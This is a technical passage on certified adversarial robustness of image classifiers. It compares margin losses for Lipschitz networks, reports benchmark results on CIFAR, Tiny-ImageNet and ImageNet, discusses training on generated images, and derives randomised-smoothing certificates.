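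Sharpening the softmax does not solve the problem, because ordinary cross-entropy rewards confidence and has no target radius. For example, multiplying the logits by 64 before the softmax gives the true class a probability of 99.8% at a margin of just 0.1. The loss is then almost zero, so training does little to enlarge the margin, but the certified radius is still 0.071.

### Four losses with a target radius

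In the formulas below, y is the true class, M is its margin over the best other class, and ε is the target radius.

The hinge loss is the most direct:

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

The loss is zero when the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. For every other image, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 1, no matter how badly the network misclassifies the image.

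Prach and Lampert use a smoother version with an offset u and a temperature t. Their loss subtracts u from the true logit, divides all the logits by t, and applies softmax. If p is the resulting probability of the true class, the loss is

−t · log p.

With u = √2 · L · ε, the offset has the same effect as the amount that Lipschitz-margin training adds to the other logits. The temperature t controls how sharply the push falls off near the target. Prach and Lampert chose t = 1/4 and u = √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1 for a 1-Lipschitz network. With these values, the push stays close to 1 for margins below 1/2.

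EMMA, short for efficient margin maximisation, is the loss that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced with LiResNet. It gives every rival class its own offset. Let K_i be the Lipschitz bound for the lead of y over class i. The loss is

−log( exp(F_y) / Σ_i exp(F_i + ε_i K_i) ),

where ε_i is the radius (F_y − F_i)/K_i, raised to 0 if it is negative and lowered to ε if it is larger. For the true class itself the added term is zero. The program treats ε_i as a constant when it computes gradients. There are three cases for a rival:

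- If the true class leads by enough to certify ε, the rival gets the full bonus, ε · K_i.
- If the true class leads by less, the bonus cancels the lead exactly, and the two classes tie.
- If the rival is ahead, it gets no bonus.

EMMA therefore never demands much more than the network has already achieved on an image, and the demand grows as the radius does.

Logit annealing, which Lai and colleagues proposed in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), multiplies the offset-temperature loss by a factor that vanishes as p approaches 1:

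−t · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Brau and colleagues explain the purpose: the optimiser should not use capacity on images whose margins already exceed the target comfortably.

The table shows the push on the confident image, the borderline image, and a third image with a margin of 0.7, just above the 0.599 needed at ε = 108/255. The network has two classes and L = 1, and the settings are t = 0.1 and β = 5. EMMA has no temperature, so its row uses logits and K_i multiplied by ten, which has the same effect as t = 0.1 and changes no certified radius.

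| Loss | Margin 1.1 | Margin 0.7 | Margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Offset and temperature | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| EMMA | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Logit annealing | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.12 |

All four losses have almost no effect on the confident image and a strong effect on the borderline one. They differ most at 0.7, where the offset-temperature loss and EMMA still build a reserve beyond the radius that matters, while the hinge and logit annealing add almost none. A designer who wants a reserve with the hinge or logit annealing can set the target above that radius.

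In their 2021 paper on last-layer normalisation, Singla, Singla and Feizi used another approach, certificate regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss of each correctly classified image. The gradient of this term with respect to the margin is the same at a margin of 1.1 as at 0.1, so it does not favour borderline images.

### Several rivals at once

EMMA's separate offsets matter when an image has more than one close rival class. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 0.1 and another by 0.2, with everything again multiplied by ten. GloRo's extra class takes its score from the closest rival alone, so training pushes that rival's logit down with strength 0.99 and the other's with less than 0.001. EMMA's offsets bring both rivals level with the true class, so training pushes each down with strength 1/3.

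Without this, one epoch of training can push down the closest rival class and let another take its place, and the next epoch may undo the earlier work. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that during the first 100 epochs, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

### The trade-off in practice

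Prach and Lampert trained the same small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five different offsets, scaling the temperature in proportion. The table gives each offset's target radius, then clean accuracy and certified accuracy at four radii, both in per cent.

| Target radius | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
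| 1 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The network in the top row has valid but tiny certificates. It is 1-Lipschitz and fairly accurate, but it certifies hardly any images at a radius of 108/255. Raising the target from 1/16 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points and raises certified accuracy at that radius by 44.6 points.

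In every column, the best target is larger than the radius being tested. It is 1/4 for ε = 36/255 (0.141) and 4 for ε = 1. The extra distance presumably makes up for test images having smaller margins than training images. But a target of 16 is worse than a target of 4 at every radius. Few if any images can come near a margin of 16, so nearly all of them get a push close to 1, whether confident, borderline or misclassified. Training then raises the average margin, largely regardless of which images are close to the boundary.

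The same choice arises at a much larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-parameter LipNeXt on ImageNet separately for two test radii, setting the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius each time. Clean accuracy was 57.0% in the run for ε = 36/255 and 41.0% in the run for ε = 1.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Lipschitz constraint does not cause the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that these results suggest, because a 1-Lipschitz network can have the same decision boundary as an unconstrained one. If an unconstrained network has logits F and Lipschitz constant L, then F/L is 1-Lipschitz and ranks the classes in the same order, so its clean accuracy is identical.

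Dividing a network's outputs by L changes the loss. The ResNet-56 from the earlier comparison had a margin of 10.2 on one image and a Lipschitz constant of at least 103, so its margin after the division is at most 0.099. With two classes, softmax turns this into a probability of at most about 52%, so the cross-entropy loss is almost as high as it would be at 50%, even though the prediction is correct. A softmax temperature of 1/L restores the original probabilities. A 1-Lipschitz network that seems unable to fit its training data may therefore just have the wrong temperature.

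Prach and Lampert's top row, which has the lowest temperature, is consistent with this. Its clean accuracy is 79.8%, only 3.6 points below that of an ordinary convolutional network they trained for comparison. The two networks have different architectures, so the gap may not come from the Lipschitz constraint.

Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L does not remove any adversarial examples. Béthune and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constraint need not reduce accuracy, but large certified radii require a decision boundary that stays far from the images.

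Whether such a boundary exists depends on the data. If two differently labelled images are only 0.2 apart in L2 distance, their margins add up to at most 0.283, but certifying both at 36/255 requires a total of 0.4. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in several image datasets and found the classes well separated. On CIFAR-10, the closest differently labelled images were about 0.21 apart in the maximum norm, several times the usual attack size of 8/255. This guarantees an L2 distance of only 0.21, less than the 72/255 (about 0.28) needed to certify both images at 36/255. The actual L2 distances are probably much larger, because two photographs usually differ in thousands of values.

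Hu, Zou and colleagues likewise state that 100% certified accuracy is achievable on many standard datasets. Leino and colleagues show how to construct a certifiable classifier for any well-separated set of images, which supports this claim, but the construction needs every label in advance. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible on these datasets, but a network may not be able to learn both from 50,000 examples.

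In *Intriguing properties of robust classification* (2025), Prach and Lampert argue that the difficulty is the amount of data needed. They construct a problem for which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. They also find directions in real image data along which the classes differ only slightly. An ordinary classifier can use these differences to label new images, but a small perturbation would reverse them, so a robust classifier has to rely on patterns that take more examples to learn.

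Networks trained with current methods on the available data lose some clean accuracy when they are made more robust, but it is too strong to claim that this loss is unavoidable on these datasets. Most of the recent progress has come from larger networks and more training images, which can raise both clean and certified accuracy.

### From underfitting to robust overfitting

For years, Lipschitz-bounded networks could not fit their training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, note that LiResNet improved little beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels each, and at that size it still couldn't overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that small amounts of slack in the layers' bounds multiply with depth and over-regularise the network. Large fully connected layers tend to cause overfitting in ordinary training, but adding eight of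 them near the end of the network raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%.

Theory also gives a reason to expect underfitting. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary requires d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the dimension of the data. If a non-smooth boundary needs one parameter per image, a smooth one would need about 154 million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it ignores constants and takes d to be the full 3,072 pixel values per image.

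LipNeXt is large enough to show robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described for adversarial training in 2020. The network learns large margins on the training images that do not carry over to new images, even though its predictions on new images keep improving. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, without generated data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 71.2% to 73.2%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They report that enlarging the network further kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They attribute the overfitting to the small size of the dataset.

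### Training on generated images

A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, can supply more training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared several ways of using such images to train the same network. Each batch mixed real and generated images in a fixed ratio. The generated images came from IDDPM or the newer EDM, whose images score better on a standard measure of quality. The table shows certified accuracy (%) at a radius of 36/255.

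| Generator | Filtered | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | No | 1 : 1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | Yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | No | 1 : 1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | Yes | 0 : 1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Most of the gain comes from using generated images at all. The older generator without a filter adds 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, and all later refinements together add another 2.5. A network trained only on generated images did 6.2 points better than one trained only on real images.

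It is not obvious why generated images help, because Hu, Leino and colleagues trained each EDM generator only on the corresponding dataset's training set, so its images add no outside information. They suggest that these images help by being easier to classify on average. A real training set includes outliers and images close to the boundary, and a Lipschitz-bounded network uses much of its capacity to memorise them. Adding easy images reduces the share of these hard ones, so the network can use more of its capacity to place the boundary far from typical images. In ordinary training, networks fit hard images easily, and adding too many generated images can lower test accuracy.

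The filter uses outside data. Hu, Leino and colleagues took a ResNeXt classifier pre-trained on 940 million other images and fitted only its last layer to each dataset. They then discarded the 20% of generated images for which the classifier had the least confidence in the intended label. At a 1:1 ratio with EDM, the filter added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where generated images more often fail to match their label. Certificates remain valid whatever the training data, but the best results in this table do not come from the CIFAR training sets alone, although the outside data seems to account for only a small part of the gain.

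LipNeXt's CIFAR experiments with extra data use the images that Hu, Leino and colleagues provided, so the same caution probably applies. With these images, the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Doubling the network's size then raised certified accuracy at all three standard radii on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the extra images relieved the overfitting. The gain is smaller on ImageNet, where Hu and colleagues list a BRO network whose certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 37.6% to 40.7% with generated images, while its clean accuracy rose from 49.3% to 52.3%.

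Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues studied the same question in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) and found, according to Brau and colleagues, that certified accuracy keeps rising with the number of generated images.

### How far more data can go

Prach and Lampert (2025) also measured how certified accuracy depends on the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Brau and colleagues summarise the relationship as logarithmic, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5% certified accuracy. If this means percentage points, the 8.9 points that generated images added in the table above correspond to about 1.8 doublings, or increasing the training set from 50,000 to roughly 170,000 real images. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different networks.

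Because the gain is logarithmic, another 10 points would require four times as many images, and another 20 points sixteen times as many. The rule must stop holding before accuracy reaches 100%, and a measurement on subsets of CIFAR-10 cannot show where.

Adversarial training, which offers no certificates, has gone much further in this direction. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 74% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law levels off at about 90%, and they estimate that reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

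## Certified accuracy on standard image benchmarks

For networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 rose from 61.4% in 2021 to 73.2% in 2026. LipNeXt reached 81.7% with generated images in its training set.

### CIFAR-10

The table follows the list of results Hu and colleagues published with LipNeXt in January 2026. The LiResNet row with generated images and the SOC row with a small final network, which their list omits, come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, which introduced BRONet. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

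| Network | Year | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21M | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 2021 | 27M | No | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 2022 | 18M | No | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL | 2022 | 236M | No | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SOC, small final network | 2022 | 40M | No | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
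| SLL | 2023 | 236M | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | Yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
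| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At a radius of 36/255, the Cayley network trained without generated images certifies 61.4% of the test images, BRONet 70.6% and the larger LipNeXt 73.2%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 74.6% to 85.0%. Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. The version with 64 million parameters, slightly smaller than BRONet, is only 0.6 points ahead of it at this radius. But size does not always help. The CPL network has 13 times as many parameters as the LOT network and certifies almost the same share of images.

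The order changes at 108/255. The AOL network from 2022 certifies 49.0% there and SLL certifies 47.1%, both ahead of the best LipNeXt trained without extra data, at 45.9%. AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is just 22.6 points lower, compared with a drop of 41.7 points for the larger LipNeXt.

The training target probably explains most of this. Prach and Lampert trained AOL for a radius of 1, and even their small AOL network with that target reached 47.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report results at all three radii from a single LipNeXt of each size, so their results do not show how well a LipNeXt trained for larger radii would do.

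### How much the layer matters

The rows of the table differ in network size, training data, target radius and number of training runs, as well as in layers. To isolate the effect of the layers, Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained every version with generated images and the logit annealing loss. The choice of layer made far less difference than the architecture, loss and data together. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO, while the Cayley version reached 77.7%, 16.3 points more than the original Cayley network.

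The remaining gap of 1.9 points may not be due to the type of layer alone, because the networks also differed in depth. To fit them into memory, Lai and colleagues used only two layers in the main part of the LOT network and six in the Cayley and Cholesky networks, compared with twelve in the others.

An ablation on ImageNet added the three changes that turned LiResNet into BRONet one at a time. LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 35.3%. The new loss raised it to 36.6%, a pooling layer that preserves the L2 norm raised it to 37.1%, and BRO layers raised it to 37.6%. The BRO layers therefore contributed 0.5 of the 2.3 percentage points gained.

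Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the standard error on CIFAR-10 is almost half a point before counting variation between training runs. Lai and colleagues averaged three runs for BRONet and for their reproduction of LiResNet, but copied most of the older results from the original papers. Two of their tables list a smaller BRONet, apparently trained the same way, at 69.7% and 69.9%. Hu and colleagues don't report how much their results vary across repeated runs.

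### Seven layers with the same training budget

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compared seven layers given equal training time. Every network had the same basic convolutional architecture, loss and optimiser, and trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so networks with slower layers made fewer passes over the data. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out training images.

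The layers differed greatly in training time. CPL took only slightly longer per pass than ordinary convolutions, and SOC took about three times as long. AOL and SLL were nearly as fast as ordinary convolutions in small networks but slower in large ones, because the computation needed to rescale their weights grows with the cube of the number of channels. Cayley, LOT and BCOP took much longer.

Training memory also varied, mainly because backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of each weight map. For a 3×3 layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 image, Prach and colleagues' formulas give about 184,000 stored numbers for AOL's map, about 6.3 million for Cayley's and about 168 million for LOT's with ten rounds of Newton's method. LOT would need about 670 megabytes for this one layer in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest LOT network did not fit into the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory.

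After training, AOL and BCOP were as fast as ordinary convolutions. Cayley and CPL ran at about the same speed as each other, and LOT ran about half as fast as Cayley. Most layers needed about as much memory as an ordinary convolution, but Cayley and LOT needed more to hold their frequency matrices.

The next table gives certified accuracy (%) at a radius of 36/255 after 24 hours of training, for the best of the model sizes tested. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images.

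| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |

The best layer depended on network size. On CIFAR-10, LOT led among the smallest networks with 63.4%, but its medium version reached only 58.7%. SOC led among the medium and large networks on all three datasets with smaller images. Medium networks usually did better than large ones, which complete fewer passes over the data in a day of training. CPL led clearly on Imagenette.

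Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it combines high certified accuracy with modest computation. They suggest SOC when time and memory are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions have to be fast. They found that layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the rest, and that AOL and LOT, which start training as the identity, generally did better than BCOP and Cayley.

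These rankings apply to a radius of 36/255, which the researchers used to set the loss and choose the settings. They do not show which layer is best at 108/255, where AOL leads the published results without extra data. They also depend on the architecture, since Cayley trails SLL here on CIFAR-10 but beats it by 0.9 points in Lai and colleagues' comparison. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius.

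### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

Among models trained without generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255 rose from 29.2% for Cayley to 40.2% for LiResNet and BRONet, and then to 44.1% for LipNeXt, which has a clean accuracy of 57.4%. At a radius of 108/255, LipNeXt ties with SLL at 22.2%.

When trained with generated images, BRONet reaches 49.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255, and the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 55.2%. The LipNeXt result is somewhat irregular, because doubling the network from 256 million parameters added 4.0 points at 36/255 but only 0.7 at 72/255 and 0.8 at 108/255. Repeated runs would show whether the large gain at the smallest radius is reliable.

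LipNeXt's lead is larger on Tiny-ImageNet. Without generated images, it certifies 35.0% at 36/255, compared with 29.0% for BRONet and 26.2% for LiResNet. It also leads at the two larger radii, and its clean accuracy is 45.5%. An SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certifies 23.2% at 36/255, less than the 24.7% certified by a Sandwich network with 39 million.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ε = 36/255 and ε = 1, so each radius has its own clean accuracy in the table. Accuracies are again in per cent.

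| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (36/255 network) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (ε = 1 network) | Certified at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet, 2024 version | 83M | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
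| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255, 3.6 points more than BRONet. Training BRONet with generated images narrows the gap to 0.5 points and puts BRONet slightly ahead of the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Both LipNeXt networks still have higher clean accuracy than BRONet. The larger one leads by 4.7 points but has about 23 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues do not report a LipNeXt trained on ImageNet with generated images, so the table cannot show how the two designs compare when both have the extra data.

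At ε = 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Training for a large radius can matter more than the choice of network. BRONet, trained with generated images, certifies 21.6% at ε = 108/255, less than LipNeXt's ε = 1 network certifies at more than twice that radius.

Papers also report different versions of the LiResNet baseline. Lai and colleagues list a model with 98 million parameters, whose certified accuracy at 36/255 is 35.3% without generated images and 38.4% with them. Hu and colleagues list a 51-million-parameter model at 35.0% without generated images and an 83-million-parameter model at 38.3% with them. The certified accuracies are close, but clean accuracy differs by almost two points in each case.

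### Wider and deeper networks

In 2025, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* described 1-Lipschitz networks as lacking the usual scaling laws, the regular improvements that ordinary networks show as they grow. Hu and colleagues tested this with LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at ε = 1. They first varied the width (the number of channels) in networks with 32 blocks, then varied the number of blocks at a width of 2,048. The two networks in each row of the table have about the same number of parameters.

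| Parameters | Width, with 32 blocks | Clean | Certified | Blocks, at width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 128M | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 256M | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 512M | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Widening the network adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time the parameters double, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helps less and less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks adds nothing. The clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight blocks looks out of line with the other rows and may be a misprint.

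Hu and colleagues also compared five networks with a billion parameters each, from 8 very wide blocks to 128 narrower ones. Certified accuracy was highest with 32 blocks, at 30.0%, and lowest with 8, at 28.6%. However, the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in the table above and 28.9% in this comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. This 2.1-point gap is larger than the spread among the five networks, so the evidence that 32 blocks is best is weak. If 28.9% is the right figure, adding depth still improved certified accuracy at 128 blocks.

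On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at ε = 1. If every further doubling added as much, gaining another ten points would take nearly eight doublings, to roughly 400 billion parameters. One doubling is too little evidence for a forecast, but it suggests that reaching high certified accuracy at this radius through size alone would require a very large network.

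### How far certified accuracy falls below accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so measuring both shows how much the certificates could understate its robustness. Lai and colleagues measured both for a BRONet with 37 million parameters, attacking it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. Each range in the table runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack, in per cent.

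| Radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.1 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| 36/255 | 69.9–76.1 | 40.0–47.3 | 29.2–36.3 |
| 72/255 | 55.3–69.7 | 28.7–41.0 | 19.7–31.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4–62.6 | 19.4–35.5 | 12.3–27.5 |

On CIFAR-10 the gap is 6.2 points at 36/255, 14.4 at 72/255 and 22.2 at 108/255. The gap at 36/255 is about the same as the 5.9 points for the orthogonal network from 2019, although that test used a different attack.

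The same figures give a rough limit on how much the certificates understate the safe distance. On CIFAR-10, 69.9% of the images have a certified radius of at least 36/255, and 69.7% survive the attack at 72/255. The true safe distance that about 70% of the images reach therefore lies between 36/255 and about 72/255, so the certificates understate it by at most a factor of about two. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, slightly more images survive at 72/255 than have a certificate at 36/255, so the factor could be a little larger. These comparisons are for whole test sets, and the factor for a single image may be quite different.

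A tighter certification method could therefore raise BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by up to 22.2 points without retraining. AOL leads LipNeXt by only 3.1 points at that radius. A lead of this size could come from tighter certificates, even if the two networks are equally robust.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is wider still for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. An L2 radius of 108/255 covers every attack that changes each value by at most 1.95 of the 255 levels. The larger BRONet certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, but it classifies 68.8% correctly when AutoAttack may change every value by up to two levels. Lai and colleagues compare this with STAPS, a method that trains and certifies networks for this kind of attack. STAPS certifies 62.7% at two levels, much more than BRONet's L2 certificates can prove,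 although its accuracy under attack is lower, at 65.9%.

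## How the approach compares with randomised smoothing

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used randomised smoothing to certify 54.3% of a sample of ImageNet images at ε = 1. Four years later, the larger LipNeXt model certifies 22.4% at that radius. But LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one pass, whereas the smoothing certificates took 10,000 passes per image through two large networks, and each has a small chance of being wrong.

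### From noisy votes to a radius

Smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts the label that the base classifier is most likely to assign to an image after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is independently added to each of the image's values.

The noise used in randomised smoothing is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 194. If the image shifts by a distance of 1, the old and new distributions of noisy images still overlap, which limits how much the vote can change.

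Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction cannot change within the radius

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the certification algorithm estimates them:

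1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the likely winner.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. Assume that one rival gets all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).
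5. If the lower bound on p_A is 1/2 or less, abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "truck". The lower bound on p_A is about 0.9890, and Φ⁻¹(0.9890) ≈ 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.145. With 1,000 votes and the same 99% share, the lower bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

The simplified formula in step 4 gives a smaller radius than the full formula when several classes share the remaining votes. If the true probabilities are 0.90 for the winner and 0.05 for the runner-up, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified one gives 0.64.

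R is otherwise the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes. For two classes, the worst case is a linear classifier. Smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and R is the exact distance from the input to its decision boundary.

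### A ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of it is 3.81. The largest certifiable radius is therefore 3.81σ, even for a constant classifier, whose true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues round this maximum to 4σ, but reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and a million samples would raise it only to 4.35σ.

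The ceiling makes certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero as the radius grows. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 samples per image on ImageNet, for which the ceiling at α = 0.001 is about 3.20σ. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.60, and their certified accuracy is 38.1% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.

More noise increases the largest radius that smoothing can certify but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers' clean accuracy was 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1. A classifier can recognise objects under more noise in large images than in small ones, because shrinking a picture from 224×224 to 56×56 pixels averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter.

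### The Lipschitz constant of a smoothed classifier

Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz certificate, whatever the base classifier. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives the label c to a noisy copy of x, and let s_c(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)). *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that the score s_c is 1-Lipschitz for σ = 1, and for other noise levels the constant is 1/σ. The reason is the same worst case as before:

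1. Suppose the noisy copies of x land in the region labelled c with probability p. Moving x by δ shifts all the copies by δ.
2. Of all regions with probability p, the one that loses most from this shift is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
3. The score s_c therefore falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Applying the same argument to the move back from x + δ to x shows that it rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

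If each score has Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. Setting L = 1/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' formula.

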